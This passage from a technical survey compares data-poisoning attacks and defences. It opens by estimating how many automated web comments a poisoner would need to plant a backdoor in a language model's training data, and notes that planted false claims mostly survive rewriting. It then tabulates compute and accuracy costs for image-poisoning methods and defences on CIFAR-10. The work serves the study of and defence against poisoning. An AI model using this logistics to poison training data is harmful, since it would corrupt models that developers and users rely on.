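Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed 250 poisoned documents, so a poisoner would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. A poisoner who skipped such pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments, provided the sites allowed it. Advertisements do not work instead, because the crawler does not save their text.

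The figure of 250 documents may also be too low for some current models, because developers increasingly have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of poison Souly and colleagues had planted, which makes a model produce gibberish, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived. None of these numbers measures how much poison an availability attack needs.

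### What the trainer pays

Van and colleagues timed several defences on the same ResNet-18 and also measured how much accuracy each one lost on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Compared with ordinary training:

- HINT took 1.5 times as long and lost 0.2 points.
- Friendly noise took 1.5 times as long and lost 4.6 points.
- EPIC, a filter that drops examples whose gradients are unlike those of others in their class, took twice as long and lost 6.6 points.
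- Friendly adversarial training took 3.6 times as long and lost 2 points.

HINT comes out best, but the timings don't include the work of checking the 1,000 images.

Standard adversarial training takes more compute. It usually uses seven steps to find each worst-case perturbation, so every training step takes eight gradients instead of one. The loss of accuracy depends on how large a perturbation the trainer allows. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, a network trained normally on clean CIFAR-10 reached 91.45% accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this to 88.31% with a limit of 2 levels, 80.59% with 8, and 60.15% with 16.

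With a limit of 8 levels, a network trained on images poisoned with the linear surrogate reached 79.25% accuracy, 1.3 points less than on clean images with the same limit. Nearly all of the remaining loss therefore comes from the defence rather than the poison. Lowering the limit to save accuracy is risky. Against Fu and colleagues' noise, the network reached 82.67% with a limit of 8 levels but 42.84% with a limit of 4.

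Strong augmentation mostly takes extra time. According to Dang and colleagues, UEraser lengthens the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 30 passes to 200, and in the early passes it also tries several distortions of each image. Their own gradient search adds work before the real training starts. For each of two poisons, they ran 32 searches, four for each of eight configurations.

JPEG compression takes almost no time, since the trainer compresses each image once. At a quality of 10, it lowered accuracy on clean data by 7.6 points. Milder compression reduces accuracy less but leaves more of the poison, and a trainer who doesn't know which poison is present has no easy way to choose the setting.

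Voting ensembles add computation mainly at prediction time. If 250 networks each train on a different 250th of the data, one pass through all the parts processes each image only once, so training takes about as much computation as it would for a single network of the same size. But every prediction requires running all 250 networks. The loss of accuracy is a bigger drawback, at about 39 points for Levine and Feizi's ensemble of this size.

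Checking hashes does not change the training, but it can discard a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M as released in November 2021 with a copy they downloaded in April 2022 and found that about 175 million images, or 43% of the collection, had changed. They found no sign of an attack.

### The methods side by side

All results in the table are for CIFAR-10. For poisons, the last column gives the change in clean accuracy in percentage points. For defences, it gives the change on unpoisoned data, then the gain when every image is poisoned. The networks and poisons differ between experiments, so gaps of a few points mean little. HINT, friendly noise and friendly adversarial training were all tested against the same fairly mild mixture of poisons, which left less accuracy to regain.

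| Method | Share of data altered | Knowledge needed | Computing | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return favor poisoning, three passes | 100% | Test set, trainer's frozen network | 3 gradients per image | −27 |
| Inverse poisoning, three passes | 100% | Test set, trainer's frozen network | 3 gradients per image | +17 |
| Synthetic noise | 100% | Labels and image size | 2.5 seconds | −81 |
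| Noise from a linear surrogate | 100% | Training set | 41 seconds | −79 |
| Error-minimising noise | 100% | Whole training set at once | 28 minutes | −75 |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | Clean images to train a surrogate | 250 gradients per image, about 11 hours | −88 |
| DeepConfuse | 100% | Training set | 5 to 7 days | −63 |
| Generator network | Added images equal to 3% | Training set | About 1,300 processor-hours | −5.5 |
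| HINT | 50% | 1,000 checked images | 1.5 times ordinary training | −0.2, then +42 |
| Friendly noise | 100% | None | 1.5 times | −4.6, then +38 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 100%, anew at each step | Likely size of the poison | 3.6 times | −2, then +41 |
| Standard adversarial training, 8 levels | 100%, anew at each step | Likely size of the poison | About 8 times | −11, then +66 against the linear surrogate's noise |
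| UEraser | 100%, anew at each pass | None | 200 passes instead of 30 | No loss reported, then +64 against error-minimising noise |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 100% | None | Almost none | −7.6, then +64 against the linear surrogate's noise |
| Voting, 250 parts | None | None | Ordinary training, 250 networks per prediction | About −39, then no protection |
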